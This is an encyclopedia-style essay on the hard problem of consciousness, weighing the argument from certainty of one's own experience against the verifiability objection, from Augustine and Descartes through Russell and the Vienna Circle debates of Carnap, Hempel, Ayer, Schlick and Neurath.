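# The Hard Problem of Consciousness, the Certainty of One's Own Experience, and the Verifiability Objection

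## What is in dispute

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why the physical processes in a brain come with experience. A person who burns a hand pulls it away, cries out and is more careful next time, and also feels pain. Scientists have a fair idea of how to explain the pulling away, the cry and the caution. Philosophers disagree over whether the pain is something further that needs its own explanation, and much of their disagreement is about evidence. Each of us seems to know our own pain with more certainty than almost any other fact, but nobody else can check it.

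Some philosophers argue that no theory of the mind may leave out experience, because each person is certain of their own. Others argue that because no one else can check it, experience, taken as something beyond what the brain does, is meaningless to talk about, unreal, or at least outside the scope of science. Both arguments are older than the term "hard problem", which the philosopher David Chalmers introduced in the mid-1990s.

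### A burnt hand

Suppose someone touches a hot stove. A complete account of what then happens in the body and brain would cover at least the following:

- how nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat, and how the nervous system tells a burn from a cut or a tickle;
- how the hand comes away before the person has decided anything;
- how signals from the skin, the eyes and the muscles combine, so that the person knows which hand it is and what it touched;
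- how attention leaves the conversation and goes to the hand;
- how the person comes to say "that burns", and how the brain retrieves what it needs in order to say so;
- how the person deliberately holds the hand under cold water, and keeps clear of the stove the next day.

Everything on the list is a function as Chalmers uses the word in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), meaning a causal role that a state plays in producing behaviour. The word does not imply purpose or design. Explaining a function means finding the mechanism that performs it. Chalmers calls questions about how functions are performed the easy problems, but they are easy only in that researchers know what an answer would look like.

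The list seems to leave out that the burn hurts. Experience is what it is like, from the inside, to be in a state such as feeling pain or seeing red. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and other writers call the same thing "phenomenal consciousness" or "qualia". The word "consciousness" on its own is ambiguous, because people also use it for being awake, paying attention and being able to report what is on one's mind, which are all functions.

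The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies the performance of these functions. Someone could apparently describe every mechanism in the person at the stove and still sensibly ask why any of it hurts.

The words "seems" and "apparently" matter because the point is contested from the start. A philosopher who thinks pain is just the state that does all these jobs will say that the completed list already explains the pain.

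### The certainty argument

Anyone who presses the hard problem has to show that there is something there to explain. Many rely on an argument that each person can run in his or her own case:

1. I know for certain that I have experiences.
2. A theory that denies something I know for certain is false.
3. So any true theory must include experience.

The argument works only against theories meant to be complete accounts of the mind or the world, which are the theories philosophers use it against. A theory of the tides leaves out experience without denying it, so it may still be true.

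The argument also proves less than people sometimes think. Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical or wholly determined by the physical, can accept all three lines and add that experience is a physical process. And the argument gives me no reason to think that you have experiences.

The word "experiences" in the first line is also ambiguous. Chalmers mentions researchers who accept that experience exists as long as it means something like the capacity to discriminate and report. Nobody disputes the first line in that sense, and the argument has no opponents. The argument has force only if "experiences" means what phenomenal realists mean by it, something that is not merely a function. Illusionists hold that experience of this kind only seems to exist, and they deny that anyone's certainty extends to it.

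Most of the difficulty comes from the word "certain", which philosophers use in at least three senses. The second line of the argument is secure in only one of them.

A belief is infallible if it cannot be false when someone holds it. If my belief that I have experiences is infallible, then a theory that contradicts it is false, and the second line is secure. But someone can hold an infallible belief without having the right to be sure of it. For example, if someone guesses that 17 times 23 is 391, their belief could not have been false, because arithmetic could not have been otherwise, but it is still a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) raises this difficulty for any account of certainty as infallibility, and Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, raises it against a limited infallibility claim of his own. A defender of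 the certainty argument therefore needs a reason to think the belief cannot be false and a reason to think the believer is in a position to tell.

An indubitable belief is one that its holder is unable to doubt, whether or not it is true. People can be entirely sure of things on no good grounds. Moon, in *Certainty*, gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous. Being unable to doubt a belief does not guarantee its truth either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who cannot doubt something either has good reasons for this or does not. If she has none, her inability is only a fact about her psychology. If she has some, the reasons support the belief and the inability adds nothing. So if "certain" means "indubitable", the second line of the argument fails, because a theory may be true even though it contradicts something I cannot doubt.

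Finally, a belief may be very well supported without being guaranteed true. The belief here comes from introspection, the forming of judgements about one's own current mental states from the first-person position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) describes perhaps the most widely accepted view as being that such knowledge is more secure than other empirical knowledge, even if it is not absolutely certain. On that reading, the second line has to become the weaker claim that a theory is probably false if it denies what I have excellent grounds to believe. That is still a serious objection to a theory, but enough contrary evidence could in principle outweigh it.

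Philosophers use the terms in this area inconsistently, especially "incorrigible". Chalmers uses it for beliefs that cannot be false. The Stanford entry on certainty uses it for beliefs that the holder cannot give up, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* reports a usage in which a belief is incorrigible when nobody else can have grounds for correcting it. The later sections use "infallible" and "indubitable" instead, in the senses given above.

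Some philosophers think people can be wrong about whether they are in pain. Paul Churchland imagined a captured spy whose interrogators briefly press a hot iron against his back nineteen times, then secretly use an ice cube the twentieth time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Churchland suggests that the spy will at first react much as before and wrongly think he is in pain. Chalmers discusses a similar case, in which someone who expects a burn briefly mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one, and he grants that a belief such as "I am in pain" can be false.

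If the example is sound, people can be wrong about which experience they are having. It does much less to weaken the certainty argument, because the first line of that argument requires only that I have experiences of some kind. The spy is wrong about what he feels, but he still feels something. To refute the first line, an opponent has to argue that a person could be wrong about having any experience at all. Some philosophers defend that view, though it is far stranger than the idea that someone could confuse hot and cold.

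### The verifiability objection

The opposing argument starts from the other side of the same situation:

1. Nobody but me can check whether I have experiences.
2. A claim that other people cannot check is meaningless (or: states no fact; or: may not count as scientific evidence).
3. So my claim to have experiences is meaningless (or: states no fact; or: may not count as scientific evidence).

If the hurting is something over and above the functions of pain, it is hard to see how observing those functions could settle whether the hurting is there too. The first line can still look plainly wrong, because a doctor can see the blister, hear the cry and, with the right equipment, watch the brain respond, but these are all observations of functions and the mechanisms that perform them. The more sharply philosophers separate experience from function, the less any outside test seems to bear on experience,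 so those who press the hard problem supply the first line of their critics' argument. Someone who identifies pain with its function can reject that line, since on this view a doctor can check for pain by checking the function.

In his 1995 paper, Chalmers described opponents who deny experience on the ground that "what is not externally verifiable cannot be real". He gave this as one example of how people justify the denial and did not attribute the wording to anyone in particular. He replied that experience is what a theory of consciousness has to explain, so a theory that denies it avoids the question. A critic will ask how he can be so sure that experience exists, which leads back to the certainty argument.

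The alternatives in the second line differ greatly in strength. The charge that claims about experience are meaningless comes from the logical positivists, a movement that began among philosophers and scientists in Vienna in the 1920s. Their verifiability principle was that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on its truth. They held that most statements of traditional philosophy are, in the words of the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, "not false but nonsensical". In the example of the burnt hand, if it is nonsense to say that the burn hurts over and above everything it makes me do, then it is also nonsense to say that it doesn't. A consistent positivist therefore cannot deny that experience in the realist's sense exists, and can only refuse to discuss it.

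A critic who says that the claim states no fact can deny the claim. On this version of the objection, everyone understands the claim, but nothing in the world corresponds to it. The slogan that Chalmers attacked belongs to this version because it is about what can be real.

The mildest version of the objection is a rule about evidence. Goldman, in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (1997), describes a traditional view that scientific evidence can come only from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. This rule appears to exclude introspection, and Goldman argues that we should reject the rule rather than introspection. Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), press the objection against any theory on which experience has its own basis in the brain, separate from functions such as attention, memory and language.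 They argue that no result could confirm or refute such a theory, because researchers learn about a subject's consciousness only through what those functions produce, such as a spoken report or a button press. They conclude that all such theories are outside science.

This leaves open whether experience of that kind exists. Concluding that it is unreal because it is outside science requires a further premise, that only what science can test is real, and that premise needs its own argument. A meaningless claim cannot serve as evidence because it states no fact, but a claim that cannot serve as evidence may still be meaningful and true. Refuting the positivists therefore does not by itself refute Cohen and Dennett.

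What a rule against private evidence excludes depends on what counts as private. Evidence is private if only one person is in a position to have it. My awareness of the pain in my hand is private evidence that I am in pain, but anyone in the room can hear me say "my hand hurts" and write it down. Piccinini (2010) builds on this difference in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*. He calls a method public when different investigators can apply it to the same questions and get the same data when they do. He insists that science must exclude methods that fail this test, such as a technique for seeing people's auras that works only for those who claim the gift. Yet he admits reports of experience, because he takes the data to be what scientists collect, and any competent scientist can collect a report. Science can therefore ban private evidence and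 still accept what people say about their pains.

"Unverifiable" has more than one meaning too, and the objection is much more plausible on some than on others. Some claims are unverifiable only in practice. Piccinini mentions a lone astronomer who sees a series of events in the sky that no other observer or instrument records. Nobody can go back and look, but other skilled observers would have seen the same events had they been there. Hardly anyone thinks such events are unreal, and an objection that relied on this sense would rule out much of history.

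On the realist's account, no one but the subject can verify the pain of the burnt hand, and adding observers or improving instruments would not change that. The subject does seem able to confirm it, and a defender of the certainty argument thinks this is enough to establish the fact. The critic replies that a check only one person can make does not count as a check.

A claim may also be unverifiable by anyone, including the subject. For example, Cohen and Dennett imagine surgeons who isolate the colour areas of a patient's brain, so that these areas keep working normally but can send nothing to the rest of it. When shown a red apple, the patient recognises an apple but sincerely says that it has no colour. According to the theories that Cohen and Dennett oppose, the isolated areas still have everything needed for an experience of red. The surgeons cannot confirm that the experience is there,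 and the patient denies it. The certainty argument cannot support the claim that it is there, because nobody in this case is certain of having it. The later sections distinguish these senses of "unverifiable", the strengths of the objection and the kinds of certainty, because an argument that succeeds against one combination often has no force against another.

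## One's own experience as the first certainty, from Augustine to Russell

Philosophers used forms of the certainty argument long before anyone spoke of a hard problem. In *City of God* (426), Augustine uses one against the Academics, ancient sceptics who held that human beings know nothing and who answered any claim to knowledge by asking, "What if you are mistaken?" He replies that if he is mistaken, he exists, because someone who does not exist cannot make a mistake. He therefore cannot be wrong in thinking that he exists. He argues similarly that even if the things he loves are illusions, it is still true that he loves them.

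In *On the Trinity*, which Spade translates in *Some Passages from Augustine*, Augustine extends his reply to cover dreams and madness. The sceptic may suggest that I am asleep or insane, but I would have to be alive to be either, so "I know that I am alive" remains true. He adds that it would be absurd to doubt what we learn through the senses and from other people's testimony, and he did not try to base all other knowledge on the certainty that he is alive.

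### What the deceiver cannot make false

René Descartes did want a foundation. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) he treats as false whatever he can doubt at all, and imagines a powerful deceiver who puts all his effort into misleading him. The Second Meditation looks for something the deceiver cannot touch:

1. The deceiver can make me wrong about the sky, the earth, my memories and my own body.
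2. He cannot make me wrong that I exist, because he needs someone to deceive. "I exist" is true every time I say or think it, though the guarantee lasts only as long as I am thinking.
3. He can make me wrong about most of what I took myself to be. Having hands, eating and walking all require a body. Thinking does not obviously require one, and I cannot be deceived without doing it. I am therefore at least a thinking thing.
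4. Thinking covers doubting, understanding, willing and imagining. It also covers sensing, if "sensing" means only that I seem to see, hear and feel.

In the last step, Descartes brings in experience. He had at first struck sensing off the list because it needs sense organs and because he had often dreamed of perceiving things that were not there. He now restores it in a reduced form. "I see a light" is true only if there is a light and I have eyes, and the deceiver could make both conditions false. "I seem to see a light" can be true without either, since the deceiver fools me about the light by making me seem to see one. Descartes writes that this seeming "cannot be false".

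Descartes's argument supports that claim less well than it supports "I am thinking". Doubting whether I am thinking is itself thinking, so the doubt shows that I am. But doubting whether I seem to feel heat is not itself seeming to feel heat. To make me believe falsely that I seem to feel heat, the deceiver would have to give me the belief, but it is not obvious that he would also have to give me the feeling, and Descartes does not argue that he would. Churchland's spy, who takes an ice cube for a hot iron, seems to make a mild version of this error.

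Like "experience", "seem" is ambiguous. It can mean that I am inclined to judge that there is a light, or that I have an experience as of one. A phenomenal realist needs to separate the two, but Descartes doesn't, because he counts both as thinking.

Descartes then argues that he knows his mind better than he knows any physical object. He takes a piece of wax fresh from the hive and puts it near the fire. Its taste, smell, colour, shape and size all change, yet he judges that the same wax remains, and he concludes that he grasps the wax through his understanding rather than his senses. Any reason he has to think the wax exists is an even better reason to think that he exists. If he judges that the wax exists because he sees it, he may be wrong, but he must exist while he thinks he sees it. The same reasoning applies to everything else he observes in the outside world.

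None of this shows that the mind is not physical. Descartes says in the same meditation that, for all he yet knows, the body he is doubting may be no different from himself. *Descartes' Flash of Insight*, a recent defence of his argument, points out that he claims to know that he is a thinking thing, not that he is only a thinking thing. His argument that mind and body are distinct comes later, in the Sixth Meditation, and needs further premises.

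### Thinking without a thinker

The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg thought that even "I am thinking" went too far. He wrote in his notebooks that we know only the existence of our sensations, representations and thoughts, and that we should say "it thinks" as we say "it lightnings" (*es blitzt*, quoted in Mengaldo 2017). The "it" in "it lightnings" does not refer to anything that does the flashing.

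In *A defence of Lichtenberg*, Merlo bases his objection on the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's reconstruction of Descartes's reasoning. Descartes starts from a particular conscious thinking, moves to the judgement "I am thinking", and infers "I exist". Merlo attacks the move to "I am thinking". He imagines people who believe that every human brain supports several selves, which do its thinking together. When they notice a thought, they judge "we are thinking". Their theory may be false, but Merlo argues that they are rational and fully understand the word "I". If so, noticing a thought does not by itself entitle anyone to conclude that a single self is having it.

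Defenders of Descartes reply that a thought needs a thinker. *Descartes' Flash of Insight* reports Bernard Williams's argument that "it is thought that P" and "it is thought that Q" do not together imply "it is thought that P and Q" unless both thoughts occur in the same place, so to speak. This is a good objection to the idea that thoughts can exist entirely unconnected to anything else, but it does not show that what connects them is a self over and above the thoughts. In *The Cogito*, McGinn sympathises with the reply but argues that if thoughts need a bearer, it follows only that someone exists, whereas Descartes concluded that *he* exists.

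Lichtenberg may not have meant any of this. Hennig, in *Lichtenberg's Point*, reads him as saying that we are often passive in our thinking, which would not affect Descartes's argument. The objection matters regardless, and David Hume had already given an independent reason for it in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In the chapter *Of personal identity*, Hume reports that whenever he looks into himself he finds some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, and never a self that has them. He concludes that a person is "a bundle or collection of different perceptions", which resemblance, memory and causation tie together. This also suggests an answer to Williams, that two thoughts might belong together because of how they are related.

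Hume's evidence is odd. He allows that another philosopher may look inward and find something simple and lasting, and says he can "reason no longer with him". He then declares that everyone else, apart from a few metaphysicians, is a bundle of perceptions too.

Neither objection disputes that experience exists. Lichtenberg grants that we know our sensations exist. Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to the senses*, goes further and calls perceptions the only existences of which we are certain. He adds that they must "appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear", which would make it impossible to mistake one sensation for another. A philosopher who accepts the objections has to change the first line of the certainty argument from "I have experiences" to "there are experiences", but the revised line still contradicts any theory on which there are no experiences.

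### Russell's foundation

Bertrand Russell built a theory of all knowledge on this certainty. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he defines acquaintance as direct awareness of a thing, without inference or knowledge of truths about it. When I look at a table and touch it, I am acquainted with a brown colour and a hardness, which Russell calls sense-data. I know the table itself only by description, as the physical object that causes these sense-data, and I could be wrong that such an object exists.

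Gertler explains in *Renewed Acquaintance* that acquaintance is direct in two ways. It does not rest on awareness of anything else, and nothing comes between the person and the thing, not even a causal process. Seeing a table is not direct in the second way, because light has to travel from the table to my eye and something could go wrong on the way. Russell's test for acquaintance is whether I can doubt that the thing exists.

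For Russell, acquaintance supports meaning as well as knowledge. He holds that we can understand a statement only if it is composed entirely of things with which we are acquainted. These include sense-data, memories, our own thoughts and feelings, and general ideas such as whiteness. He thinks acquaintance with the self is probable but not certain, a partial concession to Hume. In his example, Bismarck may have been acquainted with himself, but his friends were acquainted only with sense-data that they connected with his body. Later generations think of him as, say, the first Chancellor of the German Empire, and rely on words they have read or heard. People can still talk about the same man because their different descriptions all fit him.

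On Russell's view, each person builds public knowledge on private data. The doctor who examines the burnt hand sees a blister and reads a thermometer, but she is directly aware only of the colours and shapes in her own experience. A second doctor who confirms the reading relies on his own private data, and she learns that he agrees by hearing his voice. If Russell is right, a critic who rejects private data because others cannot check them also rejects the data that every check relies on.

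The certainty argument needs a truth, that I have experiences, and acquaintance alone does not supply one, because it is a relation to a thing and a relation is neither true nor false. Someone perfectly acquainted with a shade of brown might still describe it wrongly. Passing the doubt test does not establish a truth either, since it shows only that a belief cannot be doubted. Later acquaintance theorists, including Gertler, try to connect acquaintance to truth by applying the idea to judgements.

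### Other people's minds

If I know only my own experience directly, I need a reason to think that anyone else has experiences. Descartes remarked that when he looked out of his window at people in the street, he saw only hats and coats, which might cover machines. Russell says that we know other minds only through our perception of bodies. According to Langton's lecture notes on *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell concedes that nobody can disprove the hypothesis that I alone exist, but adds that there is no reason to believe it.

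In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), John Stuart Mill gave the best-known positive argument that other people have feelings. In my own case, I observe that something happening to my body leads to a feeling, which leads to behavior. For example, a stove burns my hand, it hurts, and I cry out. In other people I observe only the burn and the cry. But their bodies are like mine, and the burn leads to the cry as regularly in them as in me, so I infer that they feel pain too.

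The usual complaint is that this argument generalises from one case. I have observed the link between burns and pain many times, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because every observation was of my own pain and so is little evidence about anyone else's.

However, one case is sometimes enough. Mill himself had noted in his *System of Logic* (1843) that a chemist may establish the properties of a new substance from a single trial, while in other matters a great many agreeing cases prove little. The difference depends on how uniform we already know that kind of thing to be. Human brains are alike in many ways, so anyone who thinks that pain depends on the brain has some reason to trust the inference. A sceptic will ask how we know that pain depends on the brain in anyone else. The chemist can settle such doubts by testing another sample, but I cannot test another mind for pain the way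 I test my own. The analogy gives me a reasonable belief about other people, but much less certainty than I claim in my own case.

### The first attacks on private evidence

Other critics doubted that a person could observe even his own mind. Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism (a forerunner of the Viennese movement), argued in the first volume of his *Course of Positive Philosophy* (1830) that nobody can split himself in two so that one half reasons while the other watches, because the observing organ and the observed organ would be the same. He also complained that philosophers had looked inward for two thousand years without agreeing on any solid result.

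Mill replied in *Auguste Comte and Positivism* (1865) that we can attend to more than one thing at a time, and that we can also study a mental act through memory, the moment after it happens. This answers Comte's charge that introspection is impossible. But memory can mislead, even over a second or two, so Mill defends an ordinary, fallible method of observation, whereas Descartes claimed certainty only about the present moment. Comte's complaint about the lack of agreement was harder to dismiss, and experimental psychologists soon gave it new support.

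From 1901 a group at Würzburg around Oswald Külpe asked trained observers to perform a mental task and then describe what had gone through their minds. Karl Marbe had them lift two weights and say which was heavier. They answered easily but found nothing in their experience that amounted to judging. Karl Bühler asked them difficult questions, such as whether they understood an aphorism, and they reported thoughts without images or words. Edward Titchener, at Cornell, held that all conscious thought consists of sensations, images and feelings, and his observers' reports agreed with this view. Titchener reported that the word "meaning" called up for him an image of the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark and soft.

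Each side could explain away the other's results. Titchener said that the Würzburg observers had described what they were thinking about instead of the experience of thinking it. His opponents could answer that people trained to look for images will find some, whether or not images play any part in thinking. No third party could inspect the disputed thoughts. By Piccinini's later standard for public methods, introspection failed here, but the failure concerned fine detail, and researchers in both laboratories assumed that their observers were having experiences.

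In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913), the American psychologist John B. Watson proposed that psychologists give up introspection and study behaviour alone, in people as in animals, with the aim of predicting and controlling it. When physicists fail to reproduce a result, he observed, they blame the apparatus or the conditions, whereas introspective psychologists blame the observer's lack of training in introspection. He expected such quarrels to go on for another two hundred years unless psychologists gave up the method. His position is the mildest form of the verifiability objection. Watson wrote that he did not know whether a world of pure experience would be left over once psychology had finished, and that the question led into metaphysics.

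## The verifiability principle applied to private experience, 1928 to 1940

Watson was content to leave metaphysical questions to others, but the Vienna Circle, the logical positivists who met around the philosopher Moritz Schlick, wanted to reject such questions as meaningless.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, gave an example in *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928). Two geographers travel to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. One is a realist about the external world and the other is an idealist, but they will agree on whether the mountain is there, and on its height and shape. They disagree only when the realist adds that the mountain is real in itself, and the idealist replies that only their perceptions are real. Neither can suggest an observation that would settle the matter, and Carnap concluded that neither has said anything true or false.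 He thought the dispute about whether other people have minds was of the same kind.

### What counts as verifiable

Schlick argued for the verifiability principle in *Positivism and Realism* (1932; reprinted in A. J. Ayer's anthology *Logical Positivism*, 1959). He argued that to understand a sentence, we must know what would make it true. We can explain its words with other words, but the explanations have to end somewhere, and they end when we point to something in experience. If no experience would count for or against the sentence, we don't know what it means. Schlick's model was Einstein, who asked how physicists would establish that two distant events happened at the same time, and treated the answer as the meaning of "at the same time".

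Schlick required only that a sentence be verifiable in principle. In 1932 nobody could check the sentence "There is a mountain 3,000 metres high on the far side of the moon", but Schlick said it would make sense even if we knew for certain that no one would ever get there, because we can say what a traveller would see. He called meaningless the claim that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any effect on anything outside it. Nothing outside the electron would be different without the nucleus, so no improvement in instruments could make the claim verifiable.

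The members of the Circle held different versions of the principle. Uebel (2019), in *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents*, separates a test of whether a sentence has meaning from a theory of what its meaning is. Carnap proposed a test in 1928, by which a sentence has factual content if we can at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its denial, even partially. Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed a theory in conversations with Schlick and Friedrich Waismann in December 1929, when he said that the sense of a sentence is the way we verify it. He also required that the verification be complete, at least in principle. Schlick followed him, and so had to treat scientific laws, which no finite number of observations can completely verify, as instructions for forming statements rather than as statements. Carnap went back to accepting partial support.

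Verifiability can be a test of whether a sentence is meaningful or a theory of what it means, and the difference matters for sentences about other minds. A dentist can find evidence for "she has a toothache", so the sentence passes the test, but this does not settle whether it describes a decayed tooth, a wince or an ache. Concluding that it means no more than the dentist's evidence requires the stronger theory that a sentence has no content beyond what would verify it.

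### Carnap and Hempel on other people's pain

Carnap drew the stronger conclusion as early as 1928. His example was "A is joyful", but the same argument applies to a toothache. I learn that someone has a toothache from her swollen cheek, her wincing and her words. Carnap argues that I could therefore replace "she has a toothache" with a sentence about these things, or about how she would react if I tapped the tooth, without losing any factual content. He admits that the ordinary sentence expresses something more, because when I say it I imagine an ache, and the only aches I can imagine are like my own. But he thinks the imagined ache only accompanies the sentence and is no part of what it states, just as a musical note might happen to come to mind when I say "that bench is small".

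Carnap's comparison is not convincing as it stands. Most people who say that someone else has a toothache mean that she feels an ache like theirs, whereas nobody who calls a bench small means that it has a musical note. Carnap dismisses this meaning because he thinks no experience could support the claim about her ache. But his own definition allows an experience to support a statement through inductive inference, and Mill had offered such an inference, from my own behaviour and feelings to hers.

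Carnap answered Mill's kind of argument four years later, in *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932). If I open a box and find matches in it, I may infer that a second box that looks the same probably contains matches too. This is a good argument from analogy, and Carnap points out that I can check its conclusion by opening the second box. I cannot do anything similar with her toothache if "toothache" means something beyond her physical condition, so he concludes that the argument has no meaningful conclusion in this case. His reply works only for someone who already accepts the verifiability principle, since Mill would say that he understands the conclusion and merely cannot check it directly.

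Carnap's second reply recalls Lichtenberg. He says that "I am angry" misdescribes what I find, because I find only anger, and that I should say "now anger". For a toothache, I should say "now toothache". This sentence has no "I" to replace with "she". If I see her wince and infer a sentence of the same form, I get "now toothache" again, which is false because I feel nothing.

Carnap's own account compares excitement to the firmness of a wooden post. When we call a post firm, we mean that its physical structure keeps it from bending under a load. No physicist thinks the post also contains a hidden firmness that its resistance merely indicates. Similarly, "he is excited" means that the person's body, especially his nervous system, is in a state that shows itself in a fast pulse, rapid breathing and vehement answers to questions. So "she has a toothache" would mean that her body is in a state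 that makes her wince when someone taps the tooth and complain when someone asks. She can be in that state while sitting still and saying nothing, just as a post can be firm without bearing a load. Physiologists could not describe such states in detail in 1932, but people could still refer to them, just as they had called things warm before they could measure temperature.

To the objection that we can simply ask her, Carnap answers that her testimony cannot give meaning to a sentence that lacks it. If bright patterns in the sky spelled out words, we would still have to decide whether the words made sense, and he thinks the same is true of the sounds a person utters. He regards her words as valuable evidence about her physical state, different from a barometer reading only in how much we can infer from them.

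Carl Hempel used the toothache itself as his example in *The Logical Analysis of Psychology* (1935). He said that "Paul has a toothache" abbreviates a collection of sentences describing the conditions that would verify it, and he gave a partial list:

- Paul weeps and makes certain gestures;
- when someone asks what is the matter, he says "I have a toothache";
- a closer examination reveals a decayed tooth with exposed pulp;
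- his blood pressure, digestion and reaction times change in certain ways;
- certain processes take place in his central nervous system.

It is hard to say how the items on this list relate to the toothache. Weeping is not necessary, since a stoical patient may have a toothache without weeping, and weeping and complaining together are not sufficient, since an actor can do both. Hempel answered that further tests would expose the actor, and that it would make no sense to call someone a pretender who passed every possible test. But the list of tests has no end, so nobody can write down the full translation. Carnap soon gave up on complete translations. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), he observed that we can derive infinitely many predictions from a single sentence, so we can only confirm it by degrees. If the tests only make a statement more probable, it is less obvious that the statement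 means nothing beyond them.

### Why Ayer treated himself differently

Carnap also applied his analysis to his own mind. He held that "I am excited", understood as a statement of science, describes the physical state of his own body. Ayer, who had attended the Circle's meetings in 1933, did not go that far. His *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) popularized the Circle's views in English, but it started from sense-contents, which are what a person is immediately aware of, much like Russell's sense-data. According to *A Logical Positivist's Progress*, a study of Ayer's changing views on other minds, Ayer held that only sense-contents can verify a statement about a physical object, and concluded that physical objects must be definable in terms of them. On this view, a statement about a table is about what people see and feel, or would see and feel, in the right conditions.

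The sentence "I have a toothache" can describe the ache directly, because the ache is one of my sense-contents. When I say "she has a toothache", I see a wince and hear a groan, but no ache is among my sense-contents. Ayer later described his 1936 view as identifying other people's experiences with what we would normally call their outward signs, and said he had had no other option. *A Logical Positivist's Progress* argues that the book's original position was subtler and that Ayer simplified it in retrospect. He went on to criticise the simpler version.

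One problem with Ayer's analysis is that "toothache" changes its meaning with the speaker. If a friend says "I have a toothache" and I reply "no, you haven't", we seem to contradict each other. But on this analysis she is talking about an ache and I am talking about her behaviour, so we could both be right. Ayer also meant his account to hold for everyone, so he has to say that each person's statements about himself describe experiences as well as behaviour. That attributes experiences to other people, which his analysis rules out. Ayer eventually accepted that the position was inconsistent, and credited the argument to his student Martin Shearn.

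Ayer was already moving away from it in *Verification and Experience* (1936–37). He writes that people say "I cannot experience your toothache" as though they lacked some power, when there is "no obstacle but our usage of words". We happen to call every ache that I feel mine. He also considers a mystic who claims to be directly aware of God. Ayer says that he cannot fully understand the mystic, because he has never had such an experience, but may readily believe that the mystic has some experience that he lacks. If statements about the mystic's experiences were only about his behaviour, Ayer could understand them fully.

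Ayer gave a new account in *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940). He argued that nothing in an ache itself makes it another person's. It is hers because of how it is related to other things, such as the rest of her experiences. Ayer inferred that I could conceivably have had the ache that is in fact hers. He concluded that I can fully understand the hypothesis that she has a toothache, and can use the argument from analogy to support it. Carnap had used a similar premise, that an experience does not in itself belong to anyone, to reject the argument from analogy.

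Schlick had given a reason in 1932 to doubt Ayer's solution. Some philosophers had imagined joining two people's nervous systems so that one could feel the other's sensations, and Schlick replied that this would only give the first person another sensation of his own. If I came to feel the ache in another person's tooth, I would know only about my own ache. Ayer made a related criticism of himself in 1946, pointing out that, as we now use words, two people cannot share one experience. *A Logical Positivist's Progress* reports that, in one of his last papers, Ayer wrote that he had still not found a solution that entirely satisfied him.

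### Schlick and Neurath on private evidence

Verification has to stop somewhere. A dentist tests "she has a toothache" by looking at an X-ray, and someone could ask how he knows what the X-ray shows. The Vienna Circle called the records of observation at which testing stops "protocol sentences". Carnap at first held that these sentences need no verification. If so, science seemed to depend on something very like the private certainties of Descartes and Russell.

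Otto Neurath, a sociologist and one of the Circle's founders, objected in *Protocol Sentences* (1932) that a protocol must name the observer. He rejected "now joy" as incomplete, and "now toothache" would fail for the same reason. A proper protocol would record that a certain person, at a certain time, said to herself that she had a toothache. This is an ordinary statement about an event in the world, and it can be wrong. Neurath imagines a scholar who writes with both hands at once, recording with his left that the room contained only a table and with his right that at the same moment it contained only a bird. We cannot keep both sentences in science, so we sometimes have to discard a protocol. Neurath thinks we may discard any protocol, including our own. He regards it as a historical accident that people hold on to their own protocols more stubbornly than to other people's.

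Neurath also argues that a language for private use would give nobody an advantage. When Robinson Crusoe reads what he wrote yesterday, he has to interpret the marks just as Friday would. If he can make use of his old notes, they are in a language that Friday could use too. So Crusoe has no evidence that only he can use. Wittgenstein later developed a different and more famous argument about words for private sensations. Neurath compares scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others.

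Schlick thought this made truth a matter of sentences agreeing with one another. In *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934) he pointed out that a fairy tale can be consistent, and that if it conflicts with a chemistry textbook, we can restore agreement by giving up either one. He added that if every book and teacher agreed but contradicted what he observed, he would keep his observations and exclaim, "What I see, I see!"

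Schlick found certainty in what he called confirmations, such as "here now pain". He agreed with Neurath that written protocols are open to doubt, because an observer may lie, misremember or make a slip of the pen. Normally a person can understand a sentence before checking whether it is true. He argued that a person understands "here now", however, only by attending to what it points to, and in doing so sees that the sentence is true. He concluded that a person cannot be mistaken about a confirmation, because understanding it and verifying it happen together.

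A confirmation lasts only as long as the act of pointing, and nobody can write it down. If I note that a certain person felt pain on a certain day in April, I have written a hypothesis. Schlick accepts that we cannot build anything on confirmations. In his account they come at the end of a test, when scientists make an observation they predicted and have the satisfaction of having been right.

Even the momentary certainty is open to question. If I attend to something, there must be something I am attending to, but "pain" may be the wrong word for it. Schlick recognized this in 1932, when he wrote that a subject in a physiological experiment can sensibly ask whether he is in pain at that moment, because "pain" stands for a class of experiences and he has to judge whether this one belongs to it. Ayer, following G. E. Moore, held that the only mistake a person can make in sincerely saying "I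 am in pain" is a mistake about words. That may be too generous, because Churchland's spy knows what "pain" means and still seems to apply it wrongly to the ice cube.

Schlick also gave no support to the certainty argument. He dismissed Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as a pseudo-statement, and he thought a correction like Lichtenberg's, "the contents of consciousness exist", was no better. Nobody can describe what it would be like for such a sentence to be false, so by the verifiability principle it has no meaning. A defender of the certainty argument will object that a sentence I could not find to be false is exactly what the argument needs, but for Schlick such a sentence tells us nothing about the world.

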